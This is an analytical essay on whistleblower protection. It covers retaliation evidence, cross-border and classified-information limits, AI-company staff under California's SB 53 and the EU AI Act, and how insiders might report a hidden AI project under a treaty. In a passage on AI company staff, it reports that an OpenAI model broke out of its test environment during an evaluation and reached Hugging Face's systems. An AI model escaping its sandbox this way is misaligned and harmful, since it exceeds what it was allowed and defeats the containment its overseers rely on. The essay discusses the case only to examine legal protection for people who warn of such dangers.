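Withholding a name doesn't help much if only one person could have known about the wrongdoing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse what happens when a wrongdoer threatens to retaliate after any investigation. If investigators act only on reports, every investigation shows that someone reported the wrongdoing. Investigators who respond too readily to reports can therefore end up receiving none, because the threat deters everyone from reporting.

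Suppose a branch manager is faking invoices, and only the branch's accountant could know. The manager threatens to get her fired if head office ever audits the branch. If head office audits only when she reports, she keeps her job by staying silent and loses it by reporting. Now suppose it audits 80% of branches where someone reports and a random 20% of the others. Her risk of being fired is then 80% if she reports and 20% if she doesn't, so reporting adds 60 percentage points to the risk instead of 100. The threat also becomes harder to carry out, because the manager would have to get her fired in 20% of the cases where she had kept quiet.

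The drawback of this solution is that head office must audit some honest branches and ignore some reports. Many workers already keep quiet because they think nobody will act, so adding random audits is probably better than ignoring many reports, if the organisation can afford the audits.

Surveys can use the same idea. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested it in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so anyone whose complaint leaked could say the system had generated it.

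For example, suppose 100 workers answer a question about harassment, and ten say yes. The system changes 20% of the 90 "no" answers to "yes", which adds 18. The company sees 28 complaints, and each has only a 36% chance (10 in 28) of being genuine. But the company knows how much noise the system added, so it can recover the true share: (0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10, or 10%.

When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Adding random complaints raised both rates to almost four times those levels, after the researchers corrected for the random complaints themselves. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%. Leaving the worker's team and supervisor out of the record had no significant effect, so workers seem to have trusted being able to deny a leaked complaint more than a promise of anonymity.

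Nobody checked whether the additional reports were true. A worker with a grudge could also have used the excuse to make a false report, but saying yes didn't protect anyone from dismissal, so workers had less reason to lie than the employees in the Hamburg experiments. The method's main weakness is that a company can't fairly punish a supervisor over a complaint that has a 36% chance of being genuine, but it can use the results to decide where to investigate.

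A company could guard against false accusations by waiting for a second complaint, but it would miss most harassment. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that among teams where someone reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second person report it. For physical harassment, the figure was 14%.

### Evidence from real workplaces

Critics sometimes cite the number of retaliation claims that fail, but a failed claim doesn't show that the original report was false. OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 claims it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to the 2018 paper. Many claims fail for reasons such as a missed deadline. Annual claims rose from 1,842 in 2006 to 3,335 in 2016, but Congress passed several new anti-retaliation laws during that period, which would increase claims even if workers were no more likely to bring weak ones.

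Better evidence comes from cases where reporting became less risky for reasons other than stronger legal protection. When US unemployment benefits rose, inspectors received more complaints and found more safety violations, which would be unlikely if most of the new complaints had been false. The additional lawsuits that followed larger rewards under the False Claims Act also didn't seem worse than earlier ones.

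However, after North Carolina cut unemployment benefits, which made losing a job riskier, a larger share of sexual harassment complaints there had merit. Lowering the risk of reporting may therefore bring in weaker cases on average. A weak case isn't necessarily a false one, though, because harassment often happens without witnesses.

None of these studies compares the quality of reports before and after an anti-retaliation law. Even a small proportion of dishonest workers could file a large share of the reports, because most workers have no wrongdoing to report. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees see wrongdoing and half of them report it. If 5% of the other 900 file an unfounded report, the company receives 45 unfounded reports and 50 genuine ones.

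The laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how many workers would do this. In the first Hamburg experiment, keeping a job was worth about €2.70, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. Real workers have much more to gain from protection, but also more to lose if someone exposes a lie. The students faced no penalty for an unfounded report and usually moved to a different employer in the next round. The instructions also described a report as asking the prosecutor to investigate, so some students may not have thought of it as an accusation.

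Protection also always worked in the game, whereas OSHA rarely finds for the worker. Because the law often fails to protect even employees who told the truth, someone who falsely reports fraud to save their job can't count on it.

Investigators also have more information than the Hamburg prosecutors, who saw only that a report existed. They can ask for documents, call the whistleblower back and compare the account with other records before they open a full investigation. These checks make it less work to reject unfounded reports, if the agency has enough staff to read them.

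## Does protection reach people who report across a border or reveal state secrets?

Usually it doesn't. US anti-retaliation laws generally don't apply abroad, even when the company is American, and both US and EU law make exceptions for classified information. Under the main treaty provision on whistleblowers, governments need only consider protecting them. Some staff at AI companies have gained new protection since 2025, but it rarely covers reports to a foreign or international body.

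### Workers outside the United States

Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for the Latin American subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a US medical device company. He said he lost his job for telling the parent company that the subsidiaries were inflating their sales figures. False sales figures can mislead American shareholders wherever the sales take place, so he had reported the kind of misconduct that Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to expose. But in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the act didn't protect him.

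US courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The employment rule against retaliation in Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't mention workers abroad. Sarbanes-Oxley also expanded a criminal law against retaliating against people who inform law enforcement, and that law expressly applies outside the United States. Judges have inferred from this difference that Congress left workers abroad out of the employment rule on purpose. They have also doubted that Congress wanted the Department of Labor to investigate dismissals in other countries, which have their own employment laws.

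The Second Circuit reached the same result under Dodd-Frank in *Liu v. Siemens* (2014). Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer from Taiwan who worked for the German company's Chinese subsidiary, said he was punished for warning his superiors about corrupt payments in sales to China and North Korea. The worker, the employer and the alleged corruption were all outside the United States, and the judges held that having securities listed in New York was not enough to bring Siemens under the law's protection for whistleblowers. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a Sarbanes-Oxley claim from a lawyer who had worked for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong, even though the lawyer was American.

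Reward programmes are more generous to foreigners. About five weeks after the ruling against Liu, the SEC announced a reward of more than $30 million, its largest at the time, for a whistleblower who lived abroad. The SEC reasoned that a reward has enough connection to the United States if the information leads to a successful American enforcement case. Paying a reward abroad is also easier for a regulator than stopping retaliation there, which would require controlling how an employer treats staff in another country.

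Someone in Liu's position may therefore qualify for an award of millions of dollars and still have no remedy under American law for being fired. The SEC's rules also deny awards to anyone who worked for a foreign government when they obtained the information, such as an official at a Chinese ministry.

### Classified information

The 1989 act protects most US federal employees even if they talk to a journalist, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for reasons of defence or foreign policy. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off certain flights to save money. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because an agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure but no statute did. The act would not have protected him if the government had classified the information.

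Employees who want to report classified wrongdoing have to use closed channels, such as an inspector general. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* describes another such channel, a recipient in Congress with the right clearance. The 1989 act doesn't cover the CIA, the National Security Agency or other intelligence agencies. Since 2012, separate rules have protected their staff when they report through approved channels, but those employees generally can't take a retaliation claim to court.

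These channels can work when one part of a government is willing to investigate another. They offer much less to someone who believes the country's leaders approved the wrongdoing. Giving classified information to a foreign government or an international inspector can be a crime, and people charged under the US Espionage Act can't defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about civilian deaths in drone strikes. In Australia, David McBride was sentenced to almost six years for giving a broadcaster military documents about alleged war crimes.

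The EU directive has similar limits. It leaves national security to the member states, doesn't override their rules on classified information, and generally excludes reports about defence procurement unless EU procurement rules cover them. An engineer who reports dangerous brakes in a civilian train may be protected in all 27 countries, but if the same engineer reports a problem with a classified weapons project, protection depends on national law, which may treat the report as a crime.

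Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave details of the country's secret nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents drugged and kidnapped him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison. After his release, Israel barred him from travelling abroad and restricted his contact with journalists. Remedies for retaliation at work, such as back pay and reinstatement, don't address penalties like these. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu wasn't reporting a breach of it, but someone who did report a secret breach could face the same treatment.

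### The UN convention and human rights courts

Under Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, each country "shall consider" measures to protect people from unjustified treatment if they report corruption in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Other articles use "shall adopt", which creates a firm duty. Under Article 33, a government could seriously consider protection, decide against it and still comply.

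The UN Convention against Corruption has 191 parties, according to the *HKS Student Policy Review* article, but the UN's crime office found that about 70% of them lacked strong enough protection. Article 33 also covers only reports of offences under the convention, such as bribery, made to "competent authorities". It would not protect an official who revealed a secret weapons laboratory unless the case also involved corruption.

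HKS Student Policy Review proposes an optional addition to the convention that would let whistleblowers complain to an international panel when their own courts are biased against them. The panel could embarrass governments that joined, but the governments most likely to imprison whistleblowers would be the least likely to join.

The European Court of Human Rights has done more, because its rulings bind the countries that accept its authority. In 2008 it ruled for Iacob Guja, whom Moldova's prosecution service had fired for leaking letters to a newspaper. The letters suggested political pressure on prosecutors. In 2013 it ruled for Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence officer who had held a press conference to reveal illegal phone tapping, even though the material was secret. The court weighed the public's interest in the information against the harm from disclosing it. Defendants charged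 under the Espionage Act can't ask a court to do this.

These victories came late and didn't fully repair the damage. Bucur held his press conference in 1996, 17 years before the ruling. Moldova's Supreme Court ordered the prosecution service to give Guja his job back, but the service soon forced him out again. The court in Strasbourg also has no authority over the United States, China or Israel.

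### When a whistleblower can get asylum

Asylum can protect someone from prison, which an employment tribunal can't do. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, applicants must be outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Whistleblowers usually have to rely on political opinion, which can be an opinion the government wrongly attributes to them.

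Losing a job is rarely serious enough to count as persecution in an asylum claim. The threat of prison may be, but governments are allowed to punish people for breaking ordinary secrecy laws. The applicant therefore has to show something more, such as an unusually harsh sentence, an unfair trial, or a prosecution that is really meant to punish dissent.

*Grava v. INS* (2000) concerned a Filipino customs officer who was threatened after exposing corrupt officials. A US appeals court held that whistleblowing against corrupt officials can express a political opinion, although a complaint about a supervisor doesn't always do so. An engineer who exposes a manager's private theft would probably fail to show a political opinion. One who exposes a secret programme that the government has publicly denied would have a better case, but the government would call the disclosure espionage.

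Having to be abroad to seek asylum is a serious obstacle for people in secret programmes, whose employers may restrict their travel. Leaving can also put relatives at risk. The choice of country affects how the public sees the whistleblower. Russia gave asylum to Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and his presence there helped the US government portray him as a Russian asset.

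### What protects AI company staff

Staff at AI companies often worry about dangers that no law forbids. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addressed part of this problem in 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal. The table compares the three measures.

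| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which reports qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
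| Who can receive them | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act | The company, national authorities, or EU bodies such as the AI Office | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with power to act |
| Foreign or international bodies | Not listed | EU bodies only | Not listed |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI system helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees outside safety roles can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, including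 violations of SB 53. Neither law protects contractors or people whose employment contracts aren't under California law.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report anonymously and receive replies. For about the first eight months, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection, because the directive didn't yet apply to the AI Act. Now a worker in Paris who reports a breach to the AI Office has the same protection as one who goes to a French authority. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so people can't use this channel to report on them.

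Senators introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025 and sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by August (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, it could also weaken California's protections.

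### One warning under three laws

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body.

Suppose the employee was a safety engineer in San Francisco who expected a break-in to cause $5 million in damage. That is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the statute would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

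The federal bill has no damage threshold, but she would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. If managers had set up a committee to study the problem, the company could argue that this was appropriate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete that condition, which they say no comparable federal law contains. They also point out that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models. These researchers don't work for the company, but they may be the first to notice that it has reported only its best results.

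She could write to the AI Office in Brussels instead. The AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, and it requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. But SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. California's general law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", which a lawyer could argue includes a foreign one. Even then, the report would have to be about a violation of US federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify.

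She also couldn't rely on European courts, which would struggle to make a California company rehire her. Unless Congress clearly extends the federal bill to workers abroad, US courts are likely to follow *Carnero* and not protect a researcher in the same company's London office.

### The argument over SB 53

Critics of SB 53 mainly object that it covers too few people and dangers. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts protected contractors, board members and all employees, and that amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed protection for most of them. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough for the law to cover. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects companies to use the law's complicated definitions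 to prolong lawsuits.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against companies. He also said AI companies had legitimate concerns about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, emphasised that it protects people who report dangerous practices even when those practices are legal. LawAI adds that safety staff are well placed to judge risks, so their reports should be better informed. It also thinks courts could interpret the definition of a covered employee broadly enough to include, for example, everyone who works on information security.

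The trade-secret argument is weak, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and a contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general isn't making anything public. The laboratory experiments give some support to the concern about unfair reports, but SB 53 already requires the person reporting to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real. Wiener's reply is partly right. SB 53 did extend California's general rules beyond violations of law, but earlier laws for railways, aviation and healthcare also covered more than violations. New York's general whistleblower law also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

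According to the text of the law that FindLaw publishes, covered employees can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, or a breach of the transparency rules that hasn't harmed anyone. They need reasonable cause for their belief, not proof. Some critics therefore overstate their case too. The *Public Press* reported that employees generally have protection only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe, but the list of incidents it relied on mainly determines which employees are covered.

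The penalties are harder to defend. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. But employees can also sue under SB 53, which uses the contributing-factor test, and a judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, even if the company appeals. Luskin notes that AI employees can also rely on California's public policy exception, which allows punitive damages. Those damages may deter a large company more than the fine.

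### Losing equity

Much of the pay at leading AI companies comes as equity, meaning shares or similar rights that employees receive in stages over several years. Engineers at Anthropic reported median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published in July by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and another nonprofit. Employees can often sell only at times the company chooses, so someone may have several years' salary in equity they can't yet sell.

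Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing almost $2 million in equity he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told the Senate that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists. But it has no provision on companies taking back equity, and it doesn't protect public criticism.

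Equity also makes it harder to compensate a whistleblower who has been fired. Suppose an engineer has a salary of $280,000 and would have received $1.5 million in equity over the next three years. If she loses the equity and is out of work for a year, she loses $1.78 million. Ordinary back pay of $280,000 would replace about 16% of that. The federal bill would double the back pay to $560,000, or about 31%. Both figures are well below the 60% that winners recovered in the first section's example, though her loss would be smaller if a new employer gave her equity.

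A court might add the lost equity, but she couldn't count on it. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled and cite a California ruling that stock options are not wages. They want the federal bill, which would double back pay, to explicitly count equity as part of that pay. This would help the employee and make retaliation more expensive. In the example, the company would owe about $3.6 million instead of $560,000.

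### Losing a work visa

Many engineers at US AI companies hold visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, such as the H-1B. If they lose their jobs, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. OSHA's investigations of early Sarbanes-Oxley claims took about twice that long on average, so a whistleblower might have to leave the country long before learning the result. Double back pay wouldn't undo a family's move or restore years of progress towards permanent residence.

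The two July documents propose different tests for letting whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily. Ganz and Koch would require reasonable cause to believe that the reported misconduct occurred. Gitau and colleagues would require credible evidence that retaliation had put the person's immigration status at risk, and would grant up to two years, renewable while the retaliation claim was pending. The second test is better for whistleblowers who make an honest mistake. Under the first, an engineer whose reasonable warning proved wrong might keep her right to sue but lose her right to stay.

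Both documents come from organisations that campaign for stronger protection, and neither measures how many people stay silent because of equity or visas. The studies of unemployment benefits suggest that the cost of losing a job affects whether people report, but they covered very different workers. A well-known AI researcher may find another visa sponsor within days, while a recent graduate whose main reference is the company she has just reported may take longer. Researchers could anonymously survey AI staff about whether they had seen a serious problem and reported it, then compare citizens with visa holders in similar jobs.

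## What protection would persuade someone to report a breach of an AI treaty?

Someone who reports a breach of an AI treaty may have more to fear from their government than from their employer. If a company hides a forbidden project from the authorities, they have good reason to protect the employee who exposes it, and ordinary anti-retaliation law can work. But if the government is hiding the project, the person who reports it needs protection from the same body that runs the police, writes the secrecy laws and may control the court that would hear a retaliation claim. No AI treaty with a verification system is in force, so nobody has tested the proposals for protecting such a person, and the evidence for them comes from other fields.

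The first section gave a worker's expected loss as r × L × (1 − a × w × c). Suppose a whistleblower has a 40% chance (r = 0.4) of being imprisoned for ten years (L) in retaliation. Without a legal remedy, the expected loss is four years. In a country where courts obey the government, perhaps a tenth of victims bring a claim (a = 0.1), one in a hundred of those wins (w = 0.01), and winners get back half of what they lost (c = 0.5). The legal remedy then reduces the expected loss by one part in 2,000, or less than a day.

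These numbers are invented and leave out harm to the whistleblower's family. But even if the chance of winning were ten times higher, the remedy would be worth only about a week. Protection has to make retaliation less likely or less harmful without relying on the courts of the whistleblower's own country.

### What the proposals offer

Insiders matter to an AI treaty because a state can show inspectors what a declared team is doing but can hardly prove that no hidden team exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this in *Verification for International AI Governance* as a basic difficulty in checking any such agreement. Several researchers have therefore proposed protecting people who know about hidden projects.

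The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop companies and governments from building AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs. It would also ban keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

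Article X of the draft covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith report an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. They can report to the coalition or to any member state. The ban on retaliation extends to criminal charges, imprisonment, violence and limits on travel. Secrecy contracts that would prevent such a report are void. Member states must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents that guarantee safe passage, and help them leave.

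Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. The coalition's Executive Council could respond by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Scher and colleagues wanted these provisions because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system don't protect informants from their own governments.

Two other clauses would worry a careful whistleblower. The coalition's technical body must protect the identity of people who report, but the same article requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An American or Chinese citizen who reported their own government would have to trust officials to treat confidentiality as an exception to that requirement. The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve by consensus any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected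 site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, an online version of the text, omits the clause about sharing everything with the two governments and requires only a majority for an inspection. A majority is easier to reach than consensus only if the council has more than two members.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on how a whistleblower could talk to the verification body, the organisation that checks whether states keep to the agreement. Encryption protects a message only in transit, so the state could still read it through a security camera with a view of the whistleblower's screen or by tampering with their computer. Under the authors' plan, the state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verification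 body secures. Every visit would last the same length of time so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out.

During a visit, employees could also check what the state has declared, since someone who has never heard of a violation might still notice that a declaration is wrong. The employer would load information onto a computer, such as training code and a list of how much computing power each project uses. An employee would read the parts about their own work while a representative of each side watched the room but not the screen. The verification body would take only a digital fingerprint of the files, which would let it check that the employer had made the same declaration elsewhere without seeing the code.

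Under the same plan, employees could describe a suspected violation in enough detail for an investigation, but they couldn't hand over AI models, data or code. Baker and his coauthors also suggest rewards and asylum, though they doubt these would be enough if a state made a major effort to keep its staff loyal and limit what each person knew.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. That rating reflects how quickly states could set one up, since it needs no new technology, and doesn't measure how many people would use it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or prevent covert projects,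 based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, and would offer asylum to their families too. Aaron Scher worked on three of these proposals, so their agreement about asylum is weaker support than agreement among independent proposals would be.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to learn what might encourage people to report violations of AI rules. They randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news articles and other sources.

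Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the sources were unclear in some cases). Harassment and unfair dismissal were the most common forms, and at least four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two were later exposed.

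The sample can't show what makes people report, because everyone in it did, including the 13 people known to have feared retaliation. To find out whether fear matters, we would need to know how common it was among people who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. If 80% of them were afraid, compared with 43% of those who reported, fear probably kept many of them from reporting. If the figure was 43% in both groups, fear probably made little difference. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent but found too little to publish.

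The sample also favours people whose reports got attention, because it comes from lists of notable cases. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on such lists, so 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. And 73% of the cases took place in the United States, where the courts are more independent than in many countries that an AI treaty would need to cover.

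Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymous reporting, witness protection for people who face violence, and S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the case for rewards rests mainly on experiments and economic theory. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. That fits other research, but journalists and whistleblowers both have reasons to emphasise good motives, which is hard to correct for fully.

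Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, and at least 83% eventually went outside it. Speaking to a manager first may be sensible in an ordinary company, but if someone discovers a secret government project, doing so lets the security service know whom to suspect.

### An engineer and an undeclared data centre

Suppose an engineer installs cooling systems for data centres in a country that has signed the treaty. Her company sends her for two weeks to a building it calls a cold-storage warehouse, where she sees thousands of AI chips. About 60 other people have worked there. She suspects that her government is hiding the site, and she expects ten years in prison if it finds out she reported it. She is married with two children, and her parents live nearby.

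Her first difficulty is not knowing whether the site is illegal. The government may have declared it confidentially, and asking her manager could reveal her suspicions. Routine visits to the verification body would help. Her company also works on declared data centres, so it regularly sends her to the verification body's office. An official there asks all visitors where they have worked since their last visit and compares their answers with the declarations. She only has to answer truthfully, without asking for a meeting, accusing anyone or knowing the law.

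A technician who works only at the secret site would probably never get such a visit, because the government wouldn't put him on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verification body could look for people missing from the list by checking publications and social media, and by comparing staff numbers with what is normal for that kind of work. Well-known AI researchers should be easier to find this way than electricians. The visits are most useful for people like the engineer, who move between declared and secret work.

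If the visits cut her risk of being caught from 40% to 10%, her expected time in prison falls from four years to one. Some risk remains because the government will look for a source once inspectors arrive at the warehouse, and it has only about 60 people to investigate. The verification body could wait until satellite images gave another plausible reason for an inspection. It could also inspect some sites at random, but the draft treaty allows challenge inspections only on credible information about dangerous activities, so random inspections would need a separate rule.

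There is fairly good evidence that people disclose more when nobody can prove what they said, as the garment workers in Bangladesh did. The experiment supports the basic idea of the visits, but no security service was looking for those workers, so we can't tell from it how much the visits would reduce an engineer's fear of prison.

Asylum could keep her out of prison, but only if she leaves before the police arrest her. The government would also learn from her departure that she had reported the site. If she left straight away, she would exchange a 40% chance of prison for near-certain exile, and her parents may suffer in her place. So asylum would probably help her most as a way out if people began to suspect her. She would need travel documents for the whole family and a country that had already agreed to take them. A right to apply for asylum after she arrived would help much less, since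 existing refugee law might not cover her.

Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws show that governments can admit people quickly when they want what those people know, but not that the offer of asylum persuaded anyone to report.

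A guaranteed income wouldn't help her in prison, but it would make exile easier to accept. She might need years to learn a language and qualify to work as an engineer again. Supporting her at $60,000 a year for ten years would cost $600,000. The best evidence that income support encourages reporting comes from the United States, where workers filed more safety complaints after unemployment benefits rose. Those workers risked their jobs rather than their freedom, so the effect could be much smaller for her. Article X mentions "assistance" for whistleblowers but doesn't specify an income.

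A reward may be worth less to her than the amount offered. Suppose the treaty offers $2 million for a confirmed report. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the Executive Council will approve an inspection, and a 70% chance that inspectors will then find the chips before someone moves them. The expected reward is $420,000, less than the guaranteed income. If her government sits on the council and the treaty requires consensus, her government can also block the inspection, and she would not be paid.

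Scher describes the SEC's programme as a direct model for rewards. But that programme pays whistleblowers out of money collected from offenders, and none of the penalties in the draft treaty would necessarily raise any, so member states would have to pay into a fund. The False Claims Act rulings showed that larger rewards produced modestly more lawsuits, but those whistleblowers already had some legal protection. Someone who faces prison would probably be persuaded more by a promise to support her family, whether or not inspectors confirm her report, than by a larger sum she may never receive. But the fund would then also have to support people whose honest suspicions turned out to be wrong.

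The threat of a penalty might make her government hesitate to punish her. Heavier penalties seem to have made American employers more careful, but those employers were subject to courts. This government is already risking sanctions by hiding a data centre, so a further penalty for imprisoning an engineer may seem small. Punishing her would also benefit the government by frightening other people who know about the site. It could charge her with tax fraud and deny any connection with her report.

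Routine visits to the verification body could make retaliation harder to hide. If a whistleblower missed her next appointment, the body could ask to see her. A treaty could make an unexplained absence grounds for an inspection, which would be a smaller and more believable threat than sanctions. The government might still release her for an hour and threaten her children if she complained, so this would work better if her family could visit too.

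Even an engineer who felt safe reporting a breach would have to believe that her report would achieve something. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one. If the engineer knew this, she might reasonably wonder whether anyone would demand an inspection because of what she had seen.

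The visits look like the most valuable protection for this engineer, because they let her report without standing out and find out whether there is anything to report. Asylum for the whole family comes next, mainly because it gives her somewhere to go if the visits fail to hide her. A domestic remedy would hardly affect her decision.

### Small teams and loyal staff

A government could try to avoid whistleblowers by telling as few people as possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy and small organisations as the obvious ways to evade detection by insiders. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 78% if 300 people know and about 10% if only 20 do.

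Large AI projects have needed hundreds of people. Baker and his coauthors counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many people who would notice a hidden data centre, including builders, maintenance workers, guards, and those who supply chips or electricity. A government can hide the building's purpose from some of them, but a builder who has been told it belongs to a bank can still report its location to the verification body.

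Secrecy is easier for research that needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the technical innovations in two leading AI models took no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A project that small has few insiders and no large building for satellites to find. AI is also taking over more of the research, which will reduce the number of people who could report. Baker and his coauthors suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations and refuse to help with them. A secret project would need someone to remove that behaviour before using the systems, and that person could become a whistleblower.

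The 0.5% chance of reporting in the example is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. A government will choose people it trusts and watch them closely. Many of them may believe that a rival country is cheating too, and that they have a moral duty to stay silent. If 300 such people each have a 0.05% chance of reporting, the chance that anyone does falls to about 14%.

Scher and colleagues reply that people who work on dangerous AI may themselves be afraid of it. Scher also proposes that leaders publicly announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. The precedent is from 1973, when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all staff to report activities outside the agency's legal role. A government secretly breaking the treaty could make the same announcement, so it wouldn't prove much to other countries. But the announcement could give an uneasy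 employee a reason to think that reporting was loyal, and would make recruiting people for the project more awkward for a manager.

### Spying, false reports and secrets

Governments may see payments and asylum as a way for rivals to recruit spies. Scher and colleagues admit that payments could look like bribing citizens to defect, and left them out of their draft. Their precedents for asylum make the problem worse, because the 1949 law was meant to serve the CIA's intelligence work. A Chinese official who read that law would probably not see an American offer of asylum as neutral.

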